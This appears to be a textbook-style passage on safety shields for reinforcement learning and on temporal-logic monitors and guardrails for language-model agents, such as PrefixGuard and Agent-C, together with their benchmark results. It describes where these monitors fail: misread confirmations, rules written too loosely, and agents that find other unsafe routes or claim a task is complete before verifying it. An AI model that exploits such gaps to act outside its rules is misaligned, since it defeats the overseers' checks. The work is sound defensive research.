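All of these guarantees concern the policy at the end of training. To explore efficiently, Perez and colleagues' algorithm treats every insufficiently tested action as if it led to certain success. For "never collide", it therefore treats an unfamiliar action as safe and tries it until it has enough samples to estimate the outcome. If the action leads into a wall, the robot may hit the wall many times before the algorithm stops choosing that action. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but a physical robot needs something that blocks the action before the first attempt.

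## Blocking actions that lead to a violation

A monitor for G ¬collision reports a crash too late to prevent it, and even a warning at (0,3) would come one step too late. A shield blocks or replaces actions that would lead to a violation. For the track robot, the shield has to block the action that leads to (0,3). The designer therefore needs to know which states are losing, meaning states from which no choice of actions can rule out a violation.

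### The track robot's losing states

The computation works backwards from the crash state. Each round marks a state as losing if every available speed leads to the crash state or to a state already marked as losing.

| Round | New losing states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2), (0,3), (1,3) | Even the lowest available speed exceeds the number of free cells. |
| 2 | (2,3) | Speed 2 leads to (0,2), and speed 3 leads into the wall. |
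| 3 | none | Every other state has a speed that leads to a state outside the list. |

The procedure ends when a round adds nothing. Apart from the crash state, 4 of the robot's 28 states are losing. The other 24 are those with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the stopping distance. A robot that brakes as hard as it can from speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. If fewer cells are free, the robot will collide whatever it does, because a higher speed uses more cells now and leaves a longer stopping distance. The robot needs three free cells at speed 3, one at speed 2, and none at speeds 1 and 0.

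The shield allows a new speed v′ only if the next state satisfies this rule. The robot first moves v′ cells and may then need v′(v′ − 1)/2 more to stop, so it needs at least v′(v′ + 1)/2 free cells before the move. That is one cell for speed 1, three for speed 2 and six for speed 3.

At (3,2), accelerating to speed 3 would use all three free cells without a crash in that step, so a filter that checks only for an immediate collision would allow it. The shield forbids speed 3 because it requires six free cells, but allows speeds 1 and 2.

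Suppose the shield replaces each forbidden speed with the fastest one it allows. The reckless policy then produces the run (6,0), (5,1), (3,2), (1,2), (0,1), (0,0), which covers all six cells and ends at rest against the wall. If the shield chose the slowest allowed speed instead, the robot would be just as safe but would take seven steps instead of four to reach the last cell.

### The safety game

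The idea of attaching a shield to a running system comes from a 2015 paper by Bloem and colleagues. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their method needs an automaton for the requirement and a model of the environment, which is a second automaton that describes which labels can follow which actions. The model may include behaviour that never occurs in reality, but it must not exclude anything that can occur. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent:

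1. Pair every state of the requirement automaton with every state of the model.
2. Mark a pair as losing if the requirement automaton has recognised a bad prefix.
3. Mark a pair as losing if, for some observation that the environment can produce, every action leads to a losing pair. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining pair, allow exactly the actions that lead to another remaining pair.

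On the track, the environment has no choices, so step 3 is the same as the rounds in the table. The environment's choices matter when an operator can sound an alarm at any moment. Suppose the robot must stand still from the step after an alarm until a reset: G (alarm → X (stopped W reset)). A robot at speed 2 cannot stop within one step, and the alarm could sound as soon as it reaches that speed, so the shield never lets it exceed speed 1, even on runs without an alarm.

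Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent acting through such a shield cannot violate the requirement, during training or afterwards, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. This second result is relative to the model, so if the designer underestimates the brakes, the shield will keep the robot slower than necessary.

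### Premises and realizability

The guarantee depends on a sound model, correct labels and a start outside the losing states. The track robot shows how each can fail:

- *Model*: at (3,2) the shield allows speed 2, which should lead to (1,2). If the robot slides one cell too far, it reaches (0,2) and crashes at the next step.
- *Labels*: if a sensor reports three free cells when there are two, the shield allows speed 2 and the robot again reaches (0,2).
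- *Start*: if someone switches the shield on at (2,3), it has no safe action to offer.

If the model is wrong, a single unexpected slide can also switch the shield off. In the construction, any observation that the model excludes leads to a "paradise state", in which the shield has won the game for good and every action is allowed. This is reasonable for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model. On a physical robot, a designer should make the shield respond to a mismatch with emergency braking instead.

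A requirement is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. In a safety game, this means the starting state is not losing. The door controller, for example, has conflicting rules for fire and intruder alarms. If both alarms can sound on the same run, the environment can force a violation, so the requirement is unrealizable and no shield exists. The designer has to give one alarm priority or show that this can never happen.

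A requirement can be realizable without being useful. The first alarm formula, G (alarm → (stopped W reset)), is realizable, but only by a robot that never moves.

### Filtering before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that cannot be retrained, since the policy does not need to know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

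When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to choose whether to penalise the proposed action or credit it with the reward of the action that the robot performed. Under the second option, the track robot may learn that "speed 3" is an excellent choice at (3,2), because the shield turns it into speed 2. If someone then removes the shield, the robot crashes. Penalties make this less likely but do not rule it out, so the shield has to stay in place after training under either option.

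A learning algorithm that converges on every MDP still converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time. For a simple invariant such as G ¬collision, the shield may need no memory beyond the current state, in which case the agent has nothing extra to observe.

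### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five environments.

| Environment | Requirement | Time to compute the shield | Result with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations, best route found in one setting |
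| Car driving round a block | No contact with walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without a diver while there is enough oxygen | not reported | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | No overflow or empty tank, and three seconds between valve changes | under 1 s | Best policy reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the smaller grid, the agent given a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for replaced ones found the best route.

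The designer of an action mask for the tank has to supply the limits of 93 and 4 litres. Solving the safety game, which has 602 states for this example, gives both limits from the formula and the flow rates.

Shields can use much simpler models than the agents they protect. The car's agent received the car's exact position and heading, while its shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. This is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning radius is about 23 pixels. But the grid shields had exact models, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs from the emulator while the agent saw only the screen. The experiments therefore do not test what happens when the model or the labels are wrong.

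### Shields that allow some risk

A safety game does not account for how likely an event is. Suppose 1% of the track robot's attempts to slow down fail and leave its speed unchanged for that step. In the game, the environment can make the brakes fail every time, so every state with a speed above 0 is losing and the shield never lets the robot set off.

A probabilistic shield instead calculates, for each action, the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. At (3,2), the risks are:

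| New speed | Next state | Lowest achievable crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1), or (1,2) if the brakes fail | 0.02% |
| 2 | (1,2) | 2% |
| 3 | (0,3) | 100% |

At (1,2), the robot must brake successfully twice in a row, so its risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. At (3,2), a shield with a 1% limit allows only braking, while one with a 5% limit also allows speed 2.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this procedure. The software generates a model, calculates the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a mask that marks each action as allowed or blocked. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, risk limits of 1% and 0.1% led to high rewards early in training and only a few violations. An unshielded agent also earned a reasonable reward but violated the requirement throughout training. The software can also set the limit to zero and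 treat the environment as an opponent, which turns the problem back into the safety game.

A fixed risk limit can block every action. At (1,2), every speed carries a risk of at least 2%, so a shield with a 1% limit blocks them all and needs a fallback. Some probabilistic shields avoid this by comparing each action's risk with that of the safest available action, so at least one action is always allowed.

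Even when a shield approves each action separately, small risks can also add up over a long run. ProbShield, which Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall published in 2025, prevents this with a violation budget for the whole run. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. That budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from the state, and the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one.

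With a 3% budget at (3,2), the robot may keep speed 2, since (1,2) requires only 2%. If it brakes, it can carry almost all of the budget forward to (2,1). The agent's state therefore includes the budget, and each action includes a choice of how to divide it.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many shields, including probabilistic ones, assume full knowledge of the safety-relevant part of the MDP. In practice, someone has to estimate the brakes' failure rate. If 10 of 1,000 braking tests fail, the best estimate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, keeping speed 2 at (3,2) carries a risk of 3.6%. A shield with a 3% limit that uses the best estimate would allow this action, even though the true risk may exceed the limit.

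In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the violation budget and build the shield for the worst probabilities within such intervals. They prove that every policy the shield permits meets the risk limit for all probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that, under some conditions on the model, the shield permits a policy that achieves practically as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the worst case.

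The guarantee for the real environment holds only if all the intervals contain the true values. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider.

To rule out transitions that never appeared in the data, the researchers assume either that someone knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known minimum.

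In experiments on two versions each of a media stream, a grid world and Pacman, the researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, shields based on best estimates often missed the required safety probability, while the robust shields met it. But with very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed, and slightly more samples gave safe policies with low rewards. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a high safety probability on their own, so the main support for the robust shields is the proofs.

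### A backup policy with a risk budget

*RECREG* trains two policies in the product MDP. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of a violation, using eventual discounting. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

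To keep the total risk below ε, the limits must add up to at most ε. For an episode of T steps, the designer can set every limit to ε/T. For endless runs, the paper suggests εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With ε = 1%, this allows a risk of 0.6% at the first step but only about 0.00006% at the hundredth, so the agent can rarely take a risk late in a run, even when it needs to.

The method has three modes, which differ in how much the designer knows about the environment:

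| Mode | Transition probabilities | How the shield estimates risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | known | calculates it from the true model | from the first episode |
| Model-based | estimated from experience | calculates or simulates it in the estimated model | after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | never estimated | learns the risk directly | only in the limit |

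The theorem that bounds the total risk by ε seems not to cover one case. It assumes that the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε, and it separately allows the task policy's actions to add risk up to limits that sum to ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the safest first step carries a 0.9% risk. If the agent survives that step, later actions can still add nearly 1%, for a total of almost 1.9%. In general, the argument supports a bound of 2ε. A designer can restore the original bound by subtracting the starting risk from ε before setting the limits. For a robot that starts at rest and can safely stay there, the starting risk is zero and the theorem holds as stated.

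The paper describes equal limits as too cautious in practice and proposes a running budget that falls only by the immediate risk of each step. This budget can miss delayed risks. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a patch of ice, where half of all runs crash, and otherwise changes nothing. Its total risk of 0.5% is within a 1% budget, so the shield allows it. Its immediate risk is zero, so if the robot avoids the ice, the budget stays at 1% and the shield allows the action again. After 100 repetitions, the probability of a crash is about 39%.

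#### Results against ProbShield

The paper compares the exact mode with ProbShield, which also needs the true transition probabilities. The two methods share two authors.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media stream | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
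| Colour bomb grid | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

*RECREG* had higher returns than ProbShield in all four environments, which the paper attributes to ProbShield's more complicated actions. ProbShield can represent the best policy in theory, but a learner may not find it. In the media stream environment, however, *RECREG* also had about five times as many violations.

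Each method missed one target. The shortfall of 0.009 in the media stream could be chance. If the figure comes from the last 100 episodes of ten runs, as in the paper's main experiments, its standard error is about 0.006. The running budget could also explain the shortfall, because a buffer usually takes several steps to empty, so much of the risk is delayed.

The two modes that have to learn about the environment did worse on strict targets. Both met all four targets of 0.95 or 0.96, but each met only one of the five targets of 0.99. In Mini Pacman, the model-free mode reached a safety probability of 0.894. The model-based mode reached 0.984, but its return was only 0.063, compared with 0.995 for the exact mode. Knowing the transition probabilities therefore greatly improved both safety and reward.

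#### Results on Seaquest

For Seaquest, *RECREG* tests the surfacing rule and the 30-step deadline discussed earlier. It uses DreamerV3, which learns a predictive model from screen images. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps and switches to the backup policy if the estimated risk exceeds 1%. The comparison includes approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier method that also simulates futures, and an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training.

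| Method | Surfacing rule: return | Surfacing rule: violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Deadline: return | Deadline: violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a shield | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

RECREG had the highest average returns, while AMBS had slightly lower violation rates. Neither is clearly better, because each method had five runs and the standard errors on both methods' returns were more than 300 points. Compared with DreamerV3 alone, the shield reduced deadline violations by about 86% but surfacing violations by only about 16%, probably because good play already follows most of the surfacing rule.

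The formal guarantee does not cover these results. The 1% limit applies to each step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits do not add up to a useful bound on the risk over a whole episode. The paper also uses too few simulated futures to satisfy its worst-case analysis, which would require about 26,500 to estimate a risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Even with that many, the estimate would be only as accurate as the learned model.

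### Where the model comes from

Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because the agent needs no model of its environment, so a shield that requires one seems to give up much of the benefit. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, because without some model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which state.

However, the model can be much smaller than the environment. A shield for the track robot needs to know only the distance to the wall and the strength of the brakes, not the robot's task or rewards. Engineers measure stopping distances anyway, so the objection is weak for collisions with fixed obstacles. It is stronger when nobody knows how the harm happens, or when the harm depends on people whose behaviour is hard to bound. A model that allows every possible pedestrian movement may leave the robot no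 safe action except standing still.

Collecting the data to learn the model can itself be unsafe, because the robust shields need samples of every action in every relevant state, including acceleration at (3,2). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect these samples in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. But a simulator is itself a model, and the confidence level covers only sampling error. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, more samples will narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

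A shield can instead learn while the agent acts in the real environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continually updates its shield from new data and describes a trade-off between safety and exploration. A shield that blocks every untested action never gets the data that might show some of them to be safe, but allowing an untested action may cause a violation the first time the agent tries it. The learned modes of *RECREG* have the same problem, since their guarantees begin only after the agent has gathered enough experience.

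A designer can reduce the risk by starting with a cautious hand-written model and relaxing it as data come in. The track robot could begin with a maximum speed of 1 and a model that assumes a generous stopping distance. Braking tests at speed 1 provide little information about braking from speed 3, so the designer would have to raise the limit one step at a time and keep enough free track at each new speed for the robot to stop even if the brakes perform worse than expected.

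## Safety formulas for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, either messages to the user or tool calls, which are structured commands such as a database lookup or a deletion. Other software executes each call and returns the result to the model. A run is already a sequence of discrete steps, so rules about it can use the same formulas and automata as rules about the track robot. Many of these rules concern order, such as checking a customer's identity before showing an address, or asking before deleting a record.

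### The confirmation rule

Suppose an office assistant may delete a record only after the user has agreed. If delete marks a step that deletes a record and confirm marks a step in which the user agrees, the rule is ¬delete W confirm. Its automaton starts in "waiting":

| Label set | Next state from waiting | Next state from cleared |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | waiting | cleared |
| {confirm} | cleared | cleared |
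| {delete} | violated | cleared |
| {delete, confirm} | cleared | cleared |

Once the automaton enters the "violated" state, it stays there. The shortest bad prefix is {delete}. A session in which neither label appears satisfies the rule. Unlike "never collide", the rule also has good prefixes, since nothing can violate it once the user has confirmed.

A formula that lets one confirmation cover every later deletion in the session is often too permissive. The formula G (delete → Y (¬delete S confirm)) requires a new confirmation for each deletion, so {confirm}, {delete}, {delete} is a bad prefix.

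The confirmation rule in the last row of the table can also miss a violation. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts an action and the response to it as one step, so a step can carry both the delete and confirm labels even if the deletion came first. One of the paper's rules forbids an agent to claim that a task is complete before verifying it. The rule is written ¬complete W (verify ∧ ¬complete), which avoids the problem because the verification must come in an earlier step than the claim. The same change to the confirmation rule gives ¬delete W (confirm ∧ ¬delete).

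Neither version links the confirmation to a particular record, so a "yes" about record 17 would also permit deleting record 18. A monitor can solve this by running one copy of the automaton for each record, with labels such as delete_17 and confirm_17. It can start each copy when the record's number first appears.

### Labels from calls and from text

A tool call has a name and arguments in a fixed format, so a program can determine with certainty whether the model issued a deletion. The designer still has to decide whether the label "delete" means an attempted or a completed deletion.

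In a customer-service case from Huang and colleagues, a customer wanted to return two items from an order and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if both were not possible. The shop accepts returns and exchanges only for orders with the status "delivered", and accepting either changes the status. One agent filed the return first, so the tool refused the exchange. Another made the exchange first, so the tool refused the return. The researchers label attempted calls, so both runs violate the rule that an order's status must permit the operation. If they had labelled only accepted calls, both runs would satisfy it. The benchmark counted only the second run as a success.

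A user's agreement usually comes as free text, such as "fine, but keep the March file", so the confirm label needs a classifier. A false collision report makes a safe run look unsafe, but a false confirmation moves the automaton to "cleared" and hides any later violation. If the classifier wrongly detects agreement in 1% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false confirmation in 20 messages is 18%. A confirmation button avoids the problem, because a click is as exact as a tool call.

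### Finite sessions without a transition model

Sessions end, so finite-trace semantics applies, and a formula such as F return has a definite truth value at the end. In one retail task, the customer wanted to return a bookshelf and a puzzle, but the agent only looked up the order. Huang and colleagues add an end marker, and the formula fails there. With end as a label, a designer can write the requirement as G (end → O return). This is a safety property, but a violation produces a bad prefix only when the session ends. A program that controls when the session ends can still keep it open to prevent a violation.

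The track robot's shield computes losing states from a model of the track. Designers of language-model agents seldom have such a model, because it would have to predict users, websites and other software. Only one of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed is based on a probabilistic model.

The designer does not need one for the confirmation rule, because the agent can always refrain from deleting. "Waiting" is therefore never a losing state, and a program only has to block the forbidden call. The same holds for any rule that only forbids the agent's own calls. Blocking the forbidden call is not enough when the harm follows later. If an agent starts a script that deletes files at midnight, blocking delete calls comes too late, just as braking does at (0,3). The designer would have to know what the script does and put the label on the call that starts it.

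### PrefixGuard: checking rules on recorded runs

PrefixGuard predicts whether an unfinished run will fail. It assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 event types, which a neural network learns from the final outcomes of past runs. It then builds a finite automaton by merging histories with similar failure risks.

Huang and colleagues wrote six safety properties by hand, three for τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks) and three for TerminalBench (command-line tasks). Each property has a monitor with two to four states. The researchers ran these monitors alongside the learned automaton on one tenth of the recorded runs and counted how often each transition occurred. The counts gave them a Markov chain, from which they computed the probability of reaching a violation. They compared this probability with the violation rate in a separate, held-out tenth of the runs.

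| Rule | Computed probability | Rate in test runs | Rate in failed runs | Rate in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench: no write before a detail lookup, ¬write W detail | 18.7% | 17.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% |
| τ²-Bench: at least one read between any two writes | 15.2% | 16.1% | 35.3% | 6.3% |
| τ²-Bench: never three writes in a row | 3.6% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| TerminalBench: never two format warnings in a row | 12.8% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 5.3% |
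| TerminalBench: at most two format warnings in total | 10.4% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench: no completion claim before verification | 8.3% | 8.5% | 11.6% | 2.1% |

The first rule has the same form as the confirmation rule. The computed probabilities differ from the test rates by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues note that the computed probability matches, by construction, the violation rate in the runs used to fit the chain. The comparison therefore shows only that two samples of the same kind of run have similar violation rates, which makes it weaker evidence for the learned automaton than it looks. The test sets contained 1,083 and 3,440 runs, so chance alone could explain gaps of about one point. The paper did not test whether the figures apply to new tasks or new agents.

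The monitors did improve the failure predictions on τ²-Bench. In one state of the learned automaton, the estimated risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%. The monitor for the second rule separated the histories that lead to this state into three groups:

- no violation and no write waiting for a read: 9.8%;
- a write still waiting for a read: 15.8%;
- a violation already: 30.8%.

On TerminalBench the gain was small, and the estimated risk was sometimes lower after a run exceeded the limit of two format warnings. Breaking a rule therefore does not reliably mean that a run is about to fail.

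The labels in these six rules are approximate, because the researchers attached names such as "write" and "read" to groups of learned events. In one τ²-Bench run, the agent reset a phone's network settings, rebooted it, switched mobile data, enabled roaming and then checked whether the phone could send picture messages. Only the reboot and the check received the label "write", and the monitor reported two writes without a read in between. The verdict was correct because the agent had made several changes without checking, but the monitor had missed three of those changes and counted the check as one.

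#### Rules with exact labels

For a second set of rules, Huang and colleagues took the labels directly from tool calls and their results. The five retail rules cover order status, matching replacement lists, quantities, available product variants and where refunds go. The first is

G ((attempt ∧ known) → status_ok),

where known means that an earlier tool result shows the order's status. A separate rule, G (attempt → known), detects calls made without that evidence. Without it, an agent that never looked anything up would satisfy the first rule.

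Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 violated at least one of the five rules, as did 19 of the 94 failed runs. In five of those 21 successful runs, the tools did not reject the offending calls, so a rule monitor can find violations that both the tools and the benchmark miss. The researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the 94 failures and then applied them to the same runs, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

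The researchers also checked every violation against the original record. Merging histories can join the start of one run to the end of another in the learned automaton, so a violation found there may never have happened in an actual run.

### Agent-C: enforcing rules as the model writes

PrefixGuard's rule checks can report a violation only after the call. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, checks each call before it runs. Its rule language has five basic forms, where P and Q are tools and the designer can attach conditions to their arguments:

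| Form | Meaning | Can a call to P violate it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P) | Every call to P meets the condition. | yes |
| Before(P, Q) | A call to Q comes before every call to P. | yes |
| After(P, Q) | A call to Q comes after every call to P. | no, only the end of the session can |
| Exists(P) | Some call to P meets the condition. | no, only the end of the session can |
| Seq(P, Q) | A call to P occurs, and later a call to Q. | no, only the end of the session can |

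Designers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". The language has no counterpart of X, so it cannot refer to the very next call. Unlike LTL, it can compare arguments. The confirmation rule for individual records becomes

Before(delete(id = r), True, confirm(id = s), r == s).

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The formula requires that for every time t at which the agent calls delete, there is an earlier time t′ at which it calls confirm with the same id, so one formula covers every record. Rules can also refer to earlier tool results and stored data, such as who owns an order.

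Enforcement has four steps:

1. The model writes a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, whether some continuation satisfies all the rules.
4. If Z3 finds one, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.

Step 3 thus tests whether the call would complete a bad prefix. Because Z3 checks all the rules together, it also detects conflicts early. For example, an agent might have to send a receipt after every refund but be forbidden to send anything after handing the customer over to a human. Agent-C then blocks any refund after the handover, because the agent could never send the receipt.

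However, the check covers every continuation that the logic allows, including ones the real tools would reject. An After rule also cannot refer to the result of the later call, so a rule that requires the agent to call a booking tool after taking a payment cannot require the booking to succeed.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can delete the rejected part of the text and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again for the whole call. On retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of tasks when it deleted only the rejected part and 36.5% when it prompted again for the whole call. Deleting only the rejected part also used 40% fewer output tokens.

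#### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A second language model played the customer. They compared Agent-C with an agent without guardrails and, for open models, with two existing systems: AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules with triggers and conditions, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model to check whether the agent follows the written policy. In the table, conformance is the share of runs that followed the policy, and utility is the share that both followed it and completed the task.

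| Model and method | Retail: conformance | Retail: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no guardrail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
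| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guardrail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5, no guardrail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |

#### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant with its rules, provided no other process changes the stored data in the meantime. A conformance score of 100% is therefore expected and mainly confirms that the software works. The utility scores are more informative, because an agent can conform perfectly by refusing every request. Agent-C usually raised utility, although AgentSpec scored slightly higher on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain comes from how utility is defined, since a run that completes the task but breaks a rule scores zero.

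Conformance also does not show that the rules match the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. As printed, the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so on its own it would allow a refund to someone else's gift card. Another printed rule is too strict because it accepts only email as identification, while the policy also allows name and postcode. These may be simplified versions of the rules in the experiments, but an agent that enforced either one as printed would score 100% against it.

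The trace contains only tool calls, so the rules do not directly constrain what the agent tells the user. The trace also omits the user's messages, so the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records consent. The model decides when to call this tool, so it acts as the classifier for the confirm label. If it misreads "not yet" as agreement, the trace contains a confirmation that the user never gave, and the deletion conforms to the rule.

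### How common temporal rules are

Temporal logic, including LTL and related logics such as one for continuous signals, is the most common formal basis in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, but only 13 of the 38 studies use it. Five of the 13 translate English into formulas, four check plans against formulas before the agent acts, and four, including the one on Agent-C, enforce the formulas. These proportions are rough because a repeat of the literature search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

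The survey also uses "safety property" more broadly than the definition based on bad prefixes. The term covers any temporal-logic formula that a finite plan can satisfy, including F refunded.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Most methods that check a plan in advance need a fixed workflow, and an agent that decides as it goes doesn't have one. They found no approach that combines sound and complete checking with scalability, correct translation of the requirements and useful agents.

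In one study in the survey, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions on τ-bench tasks, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C achieved 35% to 80% utility on the same family of tasks, which suggests that such low completion is avoidable, though the two studies used different rules and agents. Dantas and colleagues say that the 5% result needs independent replication and recommend judging enforcement by the share of tasks completed both safely and correctly.
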